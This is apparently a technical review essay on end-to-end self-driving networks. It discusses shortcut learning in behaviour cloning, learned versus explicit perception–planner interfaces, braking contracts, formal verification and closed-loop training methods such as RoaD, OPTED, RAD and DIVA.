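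Other designers have compressed the interface for speed. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) reduce each camera's features to a small set of tokens and report much less computation with no loss of accuracy. KE:SAI's planner reads only 64 BEV tokens. Much of the information in a wide interface is evidently unnecessary for these tests, although Holtz and colleagues caution that motorway driving needs a longer view and that the same compression might not work there.

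### What a narrow interface loses

Too much compression can sharply reduce performance, which fell from 82.62 to 66.44 when the token count dropped from 375 to 240. A list of boxes carries even less information, and Weng and colleagues found that a planner given boxes made larger errors than one given queries. Codevilla and colleagues accept that, in theory, the inertia problem doesn't affect systems with explicit perception, which model causes such as traffic lights directly. But they consider these systems worse than end-to-end learning in unconstrained environments, because of missed detections and unmodelled causes.

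Leaving out a cause can even encourage copying. If an interface omits brake lights, the planner has no input showing that the car ahead is about to slow, and the current speed becomes the best remaining predictor. KE:SAI gives a similar reason for supplying an image from one second earlier. A single image contains no motion, so without the earlier one the planner can infer how the scene is changing only from its speed reading. In this case, more input should weaken the shortcut.

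Planners in modular stacks copy past motion too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA V in which networks drove from overhead images, with or without the car's past positions. The network with past positions predicted expert actions better, but it averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the other network. The difference in collisions is uncertain because the counts varied widely.

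Planners can learn shortcuts even without a wide camera interface. ChauffeurNet, which reads a drawn overhead view of the scene, had the same trouble, and its designers randomly withheld the car's past motion during training. PLUTO and PlanTF work from lists of objects and a map, and according to Guo and colleagues, they rely on similar measures, such as hiding the car's own state or removing the vehicle ahead from training examples.

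### Joint training, width or cloning?

Behaviour cloning is the most likely cause of the harm. The current speed is a single number and a target point is a pair of coordinates, so the two shortcuts that worry KE:SAI most would pass through even the narrowest interface. They cause trouble because the training loss comes entirely from situations in which they work. The remedy that de Haan and colleagues tested also points to cloning, because the information needed to reject the shortcut came from outside the original recordings. They trained one network while hiding many different random sets of inputs, then found the right set to hide by letting the network act or by asking an expert about cases where the choices led to different actions.

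Changing what the planner copies can also help. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) attribute causal confusion mainly to noise in the expert's path, which reflects driving style and small control errors as well as the road. They use the network's own perception to correct the training target. Where the expert's path runs near the centre of a detected lane, they move its points onto the centre line. They also train the planner to choose the appropriate lane and penalize plans that overlap the forecast positions of other road users.

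On merging and overtaking routes in Bench2Drive, the average success rate rose from 14.89 per cent with pure imitation to 54.17 per cent with all three changes. A version without the imitation loss still reached 33.40 per cent, although its open-loop error was 2.89 m. The interface was still learned in every version, so a large improvement was possible without returning to boxes. But Huang and colleagues also gave the planner a new component for choosing lanes, and they did not measure which cues the planner used before and after the changes. Some of the gain may come from better paths through junctions. The method also depends on accurate lane detection, which is easier in a simulator than on worn or wet roads.

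*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to avoid human demonstrations entirely. It trains a teacher by closed-loop trial and error and reports leading results on three benchmarks. The camera network still learns by copying, but it copies this teacher instead of human drivers.

A wider interface makes cloning more dangerous because it gives the network more cues to copy. The compression results support this, but they also depended on data augmentation. Holtz and colleagues trained the 375-token network without an augmentation that shifts and rotates the scene to imitate a car that has drifted by up to 0.75 m or turned by up to 22.5 degrees. Its driving score fell to 66.60, almost exactly the score of the uncompressed network trained with the augmentation. Removing the off-course examples therefore lowered the score about as much as removing the compression, and neither was enough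 alone.

The case against joint training is the weakest. In the compression test, Holtz and colleagues froze the perception layers while training the planner, so planning errors could not change perception, and the wide interface still did badly. Joint training could plausibly add to the harm by training perception to make a useful landmark more prominent, but this test cannot show whether it does. The test also does not compare learned interfaces with explicit ones, since the 375 tokens are still learned features and no version of the planner took boxes as input.

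A further experiment could separate the three causes. Researchers would train eight versions of the network, one for each combination of input size (10,000 cells or 375 tokens), perception (frozen or trained jointly) and training data (recorded drives alone, or with the network's own rollouts added and labelled by PDM-Lite). If shortcuts learned through cloning explain the harm, compression should help much less once training includes the rollouts. If compression still adds about 16 points, 10,000 cells may instead be too many for the planner to search. Holtz and colleagues note that attention-based networks have difficulty finding the relevant items in a long input.

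## What can no longer be checked when the interface is learned?

Compressing an interface to 375 tokens removes some misleading cues, but engineers still cannot check the tokens against the road because no token represents a distance or a speed. They can check a list of boxes against the road, and a simple braking contract is an example of what such checks make possible.

### A braking contract in numbers

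Suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 15 metres per second. The self-driving car takes half a second to react, including the wait for the next sensor reading, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m while reacting and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 26.25 m to stop.

The interface here is a single number, the reported gap to the obstacle. The contract has two halves:

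```
perception guarantees:  reported gap is within 1 m of the true gap
planner guarantees:     it orders braking by a reported gap of 27.25 m
together:               true gap at that point ≥ 27.25 − 1 = 26.25 m
```

Engineers can test perception without a planner by parking a car at measured distances, in different light and weather, and comparing each distance with perception's estimate. They can test the planner without a camera by feeding it invented sequences of gaps. If the planner is a short rule, they may be able to prove that it brakes in time for every sequence. They can check on a test track whether the car reacts and brakes as assumed, and then combine the results by subtraction.

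The contract also limits how much testing engineers have to repeat after a change. If a new detector errs by up to 2 m, they can raise the braking threshold to 28.25 m without testing the brakes again. With 20 kinds of weather and 50 traffic situations, testing the two separately takes 70 cases, while testing every combination takes 1,000. Separate tests are enough only if weather affects the planner solely through the reported gap.

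For a learned detector, the perception guarantee is statistical. If 3,000 independent approaches produce no error above 1 m, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand similar approaches would produce such an error.

### The same driving from different numbers

A network trained only on its planning loss supports no such contract between its parts. Let f again be perception and g the planner, and let h be any invertible function, meaning that another function, h⁻¹, recovers its input from its output. Now replace f by h∘f, which applies h to perception's output, and g by g∘h⁻¹, which undoes h before planning. For every image x:

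```
g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x))
```

The new network produces the same plans, so it has the same loss and drives identically, but every value passed between its parts can be different.

For example, suppose the interface carries a gap d of 27.25 m and a speed v of 15 m/s. One possible h replaces them with a = d + 2v = 57.25 and b = d − v = 12.25. The planner can recover the gap as (a + 2b) / 3, but neither new number is a gap or a speed. Errors of at most 1 in a and b shift the recovered gap by at most 1 m. If h also divides both numbers by 100, errors of the same size can shift it by up to 100 m. The planning loss is the same in all these cases, so it does not determine the numbers' units, meanings or error bounds.

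In a real network, the planner's first layer can usually undo any invertible linear h exactly. Penalties on large weights and other influences on training may favour some versions over others, but there is no reason to expect them to favour metres.

The planning loss doesn't require perception to preserve the distance to the car ahead. If the right plan is the same whether a stopped car is 150 m or 200 m ahead, perception can produce identical features for both, and no decoder could then recover the distance from them.

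However, the argument holds only if the planner can change along with perception. If engineers freeze a planner that takes its inputs in metres, training cannot add h⁻¹ to it.

### Keeping physical interfaces during joint training

*DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) keeps a planner of this kind. Its forecaster is a neural network that takes four seconds of tracks and outputs possible positions in metres, with probabilities, for the next three seconds. A hand-written planner generates candidate paths and chooses the one with the lowest cost, based on collisions, distance to the goal, lane position and control effort. A controller then smooths the path.

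Choosing a single path would normally block the training signal, as a detection threshold does. During training, Karkus and colleagues therefore give each candidate path a probability that falls exponentially with its cost. A slight change in the forecast then changes these probabilities slightly, so training can use planning errors to adjust the forecaster.

They tested the stack on nuScenes with a cost that uses other road users' true futures. The table shows how much each forecaster reduced this cost compared with planning that ignored the forecast:

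| Training of the forecaster | Cost reduction (hundredths) | Average forecasting error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting loss only | 1.61 | 1.32 m | 0.42 |
| Planning and control losses only | 1.87 | 1.37 m | 8.01 |
| All three | 1.86 | 1.27 m | 0.38 |

With true futures instead of forecasts, the reduction was 2.25, so joint training closed about 39 per cent of the gap left by separate training.

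The last column shows what the planning and control losses leave unchecked. Negative log-likelihood is high when a forecaster assigns little probability to what actually happened. The forecaster in the second row scores 8.01 and the one in the third scores 0.38, so the second row's forecaster typically gave the true outcome about 2,000 times less probability density. Its plans were just as good because the planner's cost function ignores how widely each forecast is spread. A contract on the forecast's uncertainty would probably fail for this forecaster. Restoring the forecasting loss corrected the probabilities and didn't make planning measurably worse.

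A fixed planner can also help correct an interface mismatch. Karkus and colleagues shifted every forecasting label by 1 m, and the separately trained stack then planned worse than with no forecast. Adding the planning and control losses restored the cost reduction to 1.61 and lowered the forecasting error from 3.64 to 2.01 m. The planner works in metres, so training on planning errors moved the forecasts back towards the true positions, even though the labels were still wrong.

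The improvement carried over to ten-second closed-loop simulations, but it came mostly from better lane keeping, and the collision cost hardly changed. The simulated traffic replayed recorded paths, and the stack forecast only the nearest vehicle and received the true futures of the others. It also started from annotated tracks, so the experiments don't test the interface between a camera and the forecaster.

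*MIND-Stack* (Jahncke and Betz, 2025) extends joint training back to a sensor. On a small racing car, a network estimates the car's pose (its position and heading) from a lidar scan and the previous pose. A fixed steering rule uses this estimate to follow a precomputed path. Jahncke and Betz first trained the network to estimate the pose accurately, then trained it over 30 simulated laps per track to keep the car close to the path. The car's average distance from the path fell by 46 per cent across six tracks, and from 20 to 10 cm on one of the real tracks.

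The pose estimate is still in metres, but it may no longer match the car's real position. If the steering rule turns too little, for example, the network can compensate by placing the car further from the path than it really is. On five of the six tracks, the second stage of training included no loss for inaccurate poses. Jahncke and Betz recognize that users can't tell whether such an output is the real pose or one adjusted for steering, so they run an unaltered copy of the network alongside it. Engineers can check the copy's estimate against a requirement for pose accuracy, but the steering rule uses the altered network's estimate.

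On one track, retraining the pose network reduced the average distance from 25.8 to 23.3 cm. Tuning only the steering rule's two settings was simpler and reduced it to 22.7 cm, without changing the pose estimates. Doing both reduced it to 20.0 cm.

### What an accurate head leaves open

Most modular end-to-end networks have a learned planner and supervised heads that produce readable outputs. Adding these heads need not make planning worse. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) lists a planning score of 83.6 for TransFuser, an end-to-end planner, when it also learns to detect road users and segment the scene, and 82.6 when it does not. Engineers can test a detection head against measured distances, as they would a separate detector, so the head can meet the perception half of the braking contract.

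With a learned interface, testing a perception head does not show whether the planner uses the information the head reads. Suppose the interface contains two numbers, p and q. The head reads the gap to the vehicle ahead perfectly from q, but the planner reads only p, which follows the car's own speed. The head would pass every perception test, and the car could still brake too late. PARA-Drive's plan stays the same with its heads switched off, and UniAD's plan depends on more than the detected boxes, since it can stay reasonable when the tracker misses a car. An error bound on the boxes alone therefore cannot guarantee a safe plan.

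To find out whether the planner uses what the head reports, engineers have to change that information and see how the plan responds. For example, they could move an obstacle in a simulated frame from 40 m away to 26 m and change nothing else. If the head reports 26 m but the plan does not include braking, the planner has not responded as the interface requires. Even if the plan includes braking, the head and the planner may have responded to different features.

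Engineers could then restore the original image and change only the features, just enough to make the head report 26 m. If the plan stays the same, the planner does not depend on the information the head uses. As a control, they would also need to make an equally large change to the features that leaves the reported gap at 40 m. If this changes the plan just as much, the planner depends on information that the head's output does not reflect. The image test is still necessary because edited features may be unlike those from any real image. Even together, the tests cover only a sample of the situations in which the contract requires braking.

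Published tests are less specific. *CausalVAD* (2026) tests VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD, by adding noise to the features that relate the self-driving car to its surroundings. The strongest noise on the features for other road users raised the collision rate from 0.44 to 1.87 per cent. The same noise on the map features raised the average planning error from 0.74 to 2.35 m, so the planner evidently uses both sets of features.

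A version trained to rely less on misleading cues was less sensitive to noise, with its collision rate rising only from 0.11 to 0.38 per cent. But a planner may respond weakly to noise either because it copes well with corrupted information or because it uses less of that information. A change of known size and direction, such as moving an obstacle 14 m closer, would help to distinguish the two.

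Guo and colleagues instead remove one road user's query at a time, which at least shows which objects the plan depends on. They also warn that a stability test is circular if it deletes queries chosen with the same relevance score that was used to repair the planner. The repair masks every query scored as irrelevant, so deleting those queries changes nothing, and every planner they repaired this way had a perfect stability score. They therefore choose the test objects by other criteria. Their audit still takes its boxes, speeds and confidence values from the network's own detector, so it can't show how the planner treats a pedestrian the detector has missed.

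### A planner that has to use its explanation

Engineers can also build a planner whose choice has to pass through a layer that people can read. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues do this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional. The planner they adapted takes a list of objects from a perception module, so it is not an end-to-end network. This planner generates candidate paths, computes a vector for each path in its scene, and scores each vector for how closely the path resembles human driving.

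CW-Net replaces the scoring layer with two new layers and freezes the rest of the planner. The first converts each vector into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second scores the path from those values alone. Kenny and colleagues trained the layers on labelled scenes and on the original planner's choices. In closed-loop simulation, CW-Net's driving measures differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent.

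*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) tested CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, on a closed course or private lot. It also mentions collecting data on public roads around Las Vegas. The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. In another test, the car stopped near a pick-up zone, and the value for "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved it away from the parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on.

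The cyclist test exposed a more dangerous fault. The value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent, even though perception had detected the cyclist. The planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose paths that would have led to a collision. The car stopped safely every time because a rule-based backup intervened, so testing only the car's behaviour would have missed the fault. The safety driver noticed the low value and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds.

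The explanations also helped people who were not in the car. In an online study of 120 people, those who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impressions than a control group did (average rating of 3.37 against 5.46).

The concept names are less reliable than the road tests might suggest. In the 2024 preprint, CW-Net's mean accuracy on held-out data was 54 per cent and its precision 23 per cent, so on average fewer than a quarter of the concepts it reported matched the labels. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* nevertheless credits a training set of 130 million labelled scenes with making CW-Net accurate. The "stopped vehicle" value can therefore explain why the car braked without satisfying a contract about the road, which would require it to show that a stopped vehicle exists.

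The values also seem to carry more information than their names indicate. CW-Net computes a separate set of them for each candidate path, and if the sets were identical, every path would get the same score. The labels, however, describe the type of scene, which is the same for every path. The planner must therefore be choosing between paths based on differences that the labels do not describe.

### Proofs that bypass the interface

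A mathematical proof about driving behaviour doesn't need a readable interface, because inserting h and h⁻¹ leaves the function from image to action unchanged. Such a proof might show that a car starting anywhere within half a metre of the lane's centre will stay in its lane. It calculates bounds on the images the camera could record from those starting positions, the actions the network could output and the positions the car could reach next, then repeats the calculation from the new positions. The car can't leave its lane if the bounds on its position always stay inside the lane.

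According to *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), checking methods that work for controllers with a few inputs do not scale to camera images. Even defining which inputs to consider is hard, because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and not every combination of them is a picture that a camera could take.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and Corso (2021) replace the camera with a network trained to generate plausible images from an aircraft's state. They join this network to the controller to form a single network with only a few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. They prove that the controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. For landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) expresses a mathematical model of the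 camera as a network with weights set by hand.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) refines the method by dividing the starting states into cells. For each cell, it simulates many samples to look for a failure, then tries to prove that none exists, using smaller cells where necessary. Even taxiing can be difficult to verify. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) found a promising region that could be verified, but also problems that challenged the best available tools.

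These aircraft tasks are much smaller than driving in traffic. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that work with camera images has mainly covered runway landing and lane tracking, and that few studies handle the images directly. The number of cells alone limits the approach. If engineers divide a vehicle's offset and heading into 100 intervals each, they have 10,000 cells. If they add its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed, dividing each of those into 100 intervals too, they have 10 billion. A car in traffic also has to deal with many road users at once, and UniAD's BEV grid alone holds about ten million numbers.

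A proof that uses generated images also covers only what the generator can produce. If real glare looks different from the generated glare, the proof does not apply. The braking contract assumes a perception error of at most 1 m, which engineers can check with a tape measure. For the proof with generated images, they would have to show that the generator covers every relevant image from the real camera, which is much harder.

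### The gap nobody recorded

The braking contract has a similar weakness, because its perception half holds only where engineers have measured the error. Suppose they measured it on recorded drives in which human drivers stayed at least 40 m from the obstacle. The 1 m bound is then untested at 27 m, where the planner relies on it. The car reaches that distance because it brakes later than the human drivers did, so this is self-induced state shift.

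If the detector overestimates the gap by 3 m at that range, a reported 27.25 m is really 24.25 m. The car has 2 m less than it needs to stop, and hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s. This collision happens even though the interface is explicit and both halves of the contract passed their tests.

But it did give engineers a way to notice the problem before the drive. They could have compared the tested range (40 m and above) with the distances at which the planner relies on the bound, then parked a car at 27 m and measured the error. The planner could also flag any reported gap below 40 m as outside the tested range, although this check would miss a true gap of 27 m that the detector reported as 45 m.

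Engineers can also test an end-to-end network at 27 m by letting the whole system approach an obstacle on a test track. But retraining can change perception and planning together, so engineers would have to repeat the test for each new version. With the contract, the perception measurements remain valid when the planner changes.

After a collision, the contract also helps engineers identify which part failed. They would need an independent measurement of the gap, perhaps from lidar data analysed later:

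| What the log shows | What failed |
|---|---|
| Reported gap was 3 m too long | Perception |
| Reported gap was accurate, but braking was ordered only at 25 m | Planner |
| Both met the contract, but the car slowed at only 4 m/s² | Braking assumption |

In the last case, perhaps on a wet road, the car would have needed 35.6 m to stop. With a learned interface and an accurate detection head, engineers can still rule out an error in the reported gap, but they can't tell from the log what gap, if any, the planner used.

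In Motional's cyclist test, the object list showed that perception had detected the cyclist, so the engineers could trace the fault to the planner's inputs. In an end-to-end network with a similar fault, the detection head's output might also have included the cyclist, but without an intervention test, engineers could not have told from that output that the cyclist had no effect on the plan.

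## How can an end-to-end network be trained for the situations it causes?

Engineers can test a detector at 27 m by parking an obstacle there, but the network also needs training examples from such situations, which recordings rarely contain. Large models that combine vision, language and action still train mostly in open loop, according to an NVIDIA post on its Alpamayo driving models. Developers can supply the missing examples by adding a training stage in which the network does the driving, usually in a simulator.

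Many of these simulators rebuild recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Software fits the blobs to the recorded images and can then render the street from positions slightly off the recording car's path.

Which layers developers train at this stage also matters. If they update only the planner, it can learn a better response to the features it receives, but it can't recover information that perception loses in unfamiliar situations. Correcting the features requires images from those situations and a training signal that reaches the perception layers.

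### Turning the network's own drives into demonstrations

*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) lets a network drive through a reconstructed scene and sample several possible plans at each step. The simulator executes the plan closest to what the human driver did next. Suppose the car has drifted 0.7 m to the right of the human's path, and three sampled plans would leave it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 m to the right. RoaD executes the third, records the images and the plan, and later trains the network to copy that plan. If every sampled plan is too far from the human's path, a recovery mode blends the closest one into that path.

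RoaD raised a network's driving score by 41 per cent and cut collisions by 54 per cent on new scenes in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator built on such reconstructions. It needs neither a reward nor an expert to label new situations. But the guidance keeps the car near the recorded path, so the network trains on the start of a drift more often than on its later stages. The new images pass through the whole network, so the loss can correct perception as well as planning if developers leave the perception layers trainable.

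*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl et al., 2026) instead lets the camera network drift freely. From each situation it reaches, a second network, the teacher, takes over in a much simpler simulator that contains only a map and boxes for road users. The teacher learned to drive there by trial and error, and its path becomes the training label for the camera network. This is a form of DAgger with a program as the expert.

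They compared three ways of fine-tuning LTFv6 in AlpaSim, each with two passes through the same scenes:

| Training examples | Open-loop error | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the released network) | 4.34 m | 26.5 |
| Human drives | 0.60 m | 12.8 |
| Rollouts guided by RoaD's recovery mode | 0.75 m | 32.9 |
| Free rollouts labelled by the teacher | 1.67 m | 41.8 |

The closed-loop score is out of 100, and a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 m from the recorded path. Training the network to copy human drives cut its open-loop error, measured in recorded situations, to a seventh, but halved its closed-loop score, measured in the situations its own driving caused. The third row probably understates how well RoaD works, because LTFv6 outputs only one plan, so there are no alternatives to choose between.

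VaVAM, the other network Da Col and colleagues tested, did improve with human drives, from a score of 3.9 to 25.2. They attribute this gain to the network adapting to the rendered images and the new scenes. The teacher's labels raised the score to 37.1. For both networks, they trained only the planning decoder and froze perception, to keep it from adapting to flaws in the rendering and so that they could store and reuse its features.

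Some rollouts are more useful for training than others. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that the situations a policy reaches vary in how recoverable they are, and that the corrections collected in them can be noisy. If a car is about to hit a lorry at 10 metres per second, the network can learn little from anything the expert does next. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) therefore takes into account whether the expert can still solve a situation, and checks the expert's demonstrations by simulating the motion. It also matches the expert's field of view to the network's, so the network doesn't have to copy reactions to a car it cannot see.

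### Trial and error in reconstructed streets

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, train the network with penalties instead of corrected paths. They first train perception on labelled maps and road users, then train the planner to copy human driving, using 2,000 hours of recordings. The network then drives through 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense, risky traffic, choosing an action for each half second. The simulator penalizes it for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, or straying too far from the human's path or heading.

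A reinforcement-learning algorithm traces each penalty back to the earlier actions that contributed to it and makes those actions less likely. Between these updates, the network continues to copy human drivers so that it does not learn to avoid penalties by driving strangely. A ratio of four reinforcement steps to one imitation step worked best. On 337 further scenes, the collision rate was 22.9 per cent (about 77 scenes) with imitation alone, 14.3 per cent with reinforcement alone and 8.9 per cent (about 30 scenes) with this mixture.

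Penalties are rare and carry little information about what the car should have done. *CRAFT* (2026) identifies this scarcity of informative events as the main constraint on closed-loop reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues add training objectives that specify how the car should change its behaviour, such as slowing down when the collision lies ahead. Without those objectives, the collision rate was 24.9 per cent, slightly higher than with imitation alone, so the penalties alone did not produce the gain.

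RAD changes part of perception. Its planner takes map features, road-user features and the output of a separate image encoder as input, and the penalties adjust both the planner and that encoder. Gao and colleagues freeze the bird's-eye-view encoder and the parts that detect lanes and road users, noting that perception and planning objectives may conflict. The penalties therefore can't correct the features that describe other cars, even if those features become less accurate when the car drives too close.

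### Driving inside a learned world model

Reconstruction requires a separate model for every street, whereas a learned world model is a single network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movement. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the resulting view, and the cycle repeats. In 2025, comma.ai, which develops the openpilot driver-assistance software, proposed training a driving policy this way.

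In a learned world model, the simulated car can go places that no recording covers, and other road users can react to it if the model has learned how traffic responds. A loss on the resulting plans can also train every layer of the policy, because the policy takes images as input throughout.

However, the world model is also a network that runs on its own outputs. An image with slightly blurred lane markings becomes the input for the next image, and the blur can grow, so the world model has a self-induced shift too. It can also learn a shortcut. Recorded drivers usually brake because something is in the way, so a world model given a braking action as input may generate an obstacle to match. A policy trained in it could then learn that braking makes obstacles appear.

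*Lao Siji* (2026) tests a shipped openpilot model in reconstructed scenes rather than ones generated by a world model. Once the model controlled the car, its planned trajectories got shorter, approaching a stop. This might result from comma.ai's training or from the difference between reconstructed and real images, so the result can't be used to judge world models. The paper's remedy resembles DAgger, in that the policy drives every training scene once per round and the situations it encounters are added to those from earlier rounds. Where the car lags with nothing to yield to, the new training target brings it back to the speed of the human driver or the surrounding traffic.

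### Correcting a frozen planner

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, leave the original network unchanged and train two additions to it. They rotate UniAD's plans by up to 10 degrees, shorten some to as little as a tenth of their length and add noise. They then use HUGSIM, a simulator built on reconstructed scenes, to simulate where each altered plan would have taken the car. They keep the counterfactual drives with the highest rewards and discard any that stray too far from the original recording.

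One addition, the adapter, learns to change UniAD's plan into the best counterfactual one. The other, a value model, learns to predict a plan's reward over several steps, with separate estimates for following the route, staying in lane, avoiding collisions and driving at a suitable speed. On the road, the adapter would propose 20 plans and the value model would choose one.

On 70 scenes from a city missing from the counterfactual data, UniAD's driving score rose from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100. Much of the gain came from route completion, which rose from 39.3 to 93.7 per cent, while the score for avoiding collisions rose only from 56.6 to 69.5. On ten scenes with a deliberately aggressive road user, the driving score rose from 4.5 to 70.4.

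The value model seems to account for most of the improvement. A version without the adapter scored the same 60.9 on the ordinary scenes, although the adapter helped in the aggressive ones. Removing the value model's estimate for following the route cut the score to 5.1. The method leaves UniAD's own features unchanged. But the added components also use camera input, through a pretrained image network, so the result doesn't prove that UniAD's features already contained everything the planner needed.

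According to *CRAFT*, reinforcement learning and counterfactual training have opposite weaknesses. Reinforcement learning carries out the chosen action, so its feedback is true, but it produces few informative events. Counterfactual training gets plenty of feedback by scoring many imagined futures, but any bias in those estimates is passed on to the model. For example, if the HUGSIM simulator underestimates how sharply another car can brake, the value model will learn to prefer gaps that are too small.

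### Training through the car's response

Even a good plan can produce an unexpected situation if the car doesn't follow it. VaVAM, for example, does not receive the car's speed and tends to plan too low a speed on motorways. Its plan then implies hard braking, which the standard AlpaSim controller turns into a swerve. Da Col and colleagues limited the combined braking and cornering force in that controller, and the score of the fine-tuned VaVAM rose from 37.1 to 50.6 without any change to the network.

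Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, bring this link into training with a system called DIVA. They first measure how the simulated car responds to throttle, brake and steering, including delays and gear changes, and write the result as a program that gradients can pass through. A network called the control decoder outputs nine settings over two seconds. Twenty times per simulated second, the program computes where those settings would take the car, and the loss compares the resulting positions, headings and speeds with the expert's. The gradient of this loss passes back through the program to the control decoder and then, scaled to a tenth, to the planner.

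On Bench2Drive, DIVA had a driving score of 86.73 and a success rate of 71.7 per cent. TF++, the network it builds on, scored 83.34 and succeeded on 67.6 per cent of routes. The improvement came from the new controller. When Wang and colleagues combined DIVA's jointly trained planner with the old controller, it scored 83.80, about the same as TF++. Switching that planner to the new controller also reduced mean jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by 47 per cent.

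DIVA keeps perception frozen and adds no images from the network's own driving to training. Each two-second calculation starts from a recorded frame, sometimes with an altered speed, and reuses that frame's features. Training therefore prepares the controller for the car's response, but not perception for the view after a late brake.

### Adjusting the network on the road

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the network while it drives, using two signals that need no labels. One is how uncertain the perception outputs are, since fog or sensor noise tends to flatten their probabilities. The other is the distance between the car's current position and the position the network predicted for it a moment ago. The method adjusts a few scaling parameters to reduce both, limits the size of the change,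 and undoes it if the position error has not fallen.

These changes can affect perception and planning together. In UniAD, they alter about 0.02 per cent of the parameters and take about 47 milliseconds a frame. Heavy noise added to nuScenes images raised UniAD's average error from 0.94 to 1.38 m and its collision rate from 0.29 to 0.95 per cent. Adaptation lowered these to 1.25 m and 0.72 per cent. Under the same safeguards, the position signal alone made collisions slightly more frequent, while both signals together reversed about a third of the increase caused by the noise.

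These results come from open-loop tests with damaged images, and the position signal would be much less informative in closed loop. On a recording, comparing the predicted position with the actual one pulls the plan towards what the human driver did. In closed loop, the network itself drives. If it plans to drift half a metre to the right and the controller follows exactly, the two positions match and the method makes no correction. The signal would still reflect the effects of a slippery road or a poor controller.

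Fang and colleagues also show a closed-loop Bench2Drive case with corrupted inputs, in which UniAD collided with a car cutting in and the adapted version finished the route. One case isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from better perception or luck, especially as a small change early in a drive can alter who reaches a junction first.

### Can one signal correct every layer?

In an end-to-end network, a penalty for a collision can in principle pass back through the planner and change the features that led to the collision. This looks like a clear advantage over a modular stack, because the states that a system's own driving causes can degrade both perception and planning.

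Developers have made little use of it so far. OPTED, Model-Based Policy Adaptation and DIVA freeze the original perception layers, and RAD freezes the ones that describe lanes and road users. The test-time method adjusts less than 1% of the parameters, though these include both perception and planning.

DIVA includes a small test of whether sending the gradient further back helps. On 52 difficult routes, sending the control error back to the planner at full strength significantly lowered the driving score, and the planner's average route error was 0.207 m, compared with 0.165 m at a tenth of the strength or less. Blocking the error completely made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm at full strength to the control error growing to dominate the planner's own training signal. A training signal can therefore make a layer it reaches worse, although this experiment did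 not test perception.

Freezing perception also leaves its errors in place. If a frozen detector fails when the car is three metres behind a lorry, training the planner won't restore the lorry's outline. Da Col and colleagues' teacher, which is given true positions, scored 64.8 in AlpaSim when its paths went through the same controller, 23 points above the fine-tuned LTFv6. They list three possible reasons: the different inputs, the different output formats, and the fine-tuning, which was short and trained only the decoder.

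To settle whether fine-tuning on rollouts adapts perception to the situations a network causes or to the simulator's rendering, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the network on the same rollouts, freezing perception in only one, and then test both in the training simulator and a different one. If the copy with unfrozen perception drives better only in the training simulator, its features have adapted to the rendering.

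### Six years of driving in a day

Modular planners have their own advantage, because they can be trained in closed loop without images. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2025) applied the method from which RoaD developed to simulated traffic represented by positions and maps. After this fine-tuning, a network with 7 million parameters outperformed a related one with 102 million.

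Such practice takes much less compute than practice in rendered scenes, according to Da Col and colleagues' figures. Their teacher trained on 22 million episodes of nine seconds, or about six years of driving, in roughly a day on a single graphics card. For VaVAM, rendering and running 32 scenes of 20 seconds took 524 seconds on eight much more powerful processors, which is barely faster than real time.

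They also measured how many episodes a planner needs if it reads objects instead of images. Direct reinforcement learning took 6.2 million episodes to reach 95 per cent of the teacher's score, whereas copying the teacher took 6,800. At VaVAM's rendering speed, 6.2 million nine-second episodes would take nearly a year and a half, and 6,800 would take about 14 hours. Both times are rough because a camera network might need more episodes. Da Col and colleagues say the same rendering time constrains RAD and its 2026 successor, RAD-2.

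OPTED gives end-to-end networks some of this advantage, because the teacher does the compute-heavy exploration with objects represented as boxes, and only the student that copies it needs images. But the teacher relies on an explicit interface, consisting of a list of objects and a map. After 22 million episodes, however, direct reinforcement learning scored 93.9, against 93.0 for copying, and drove further between infractions.

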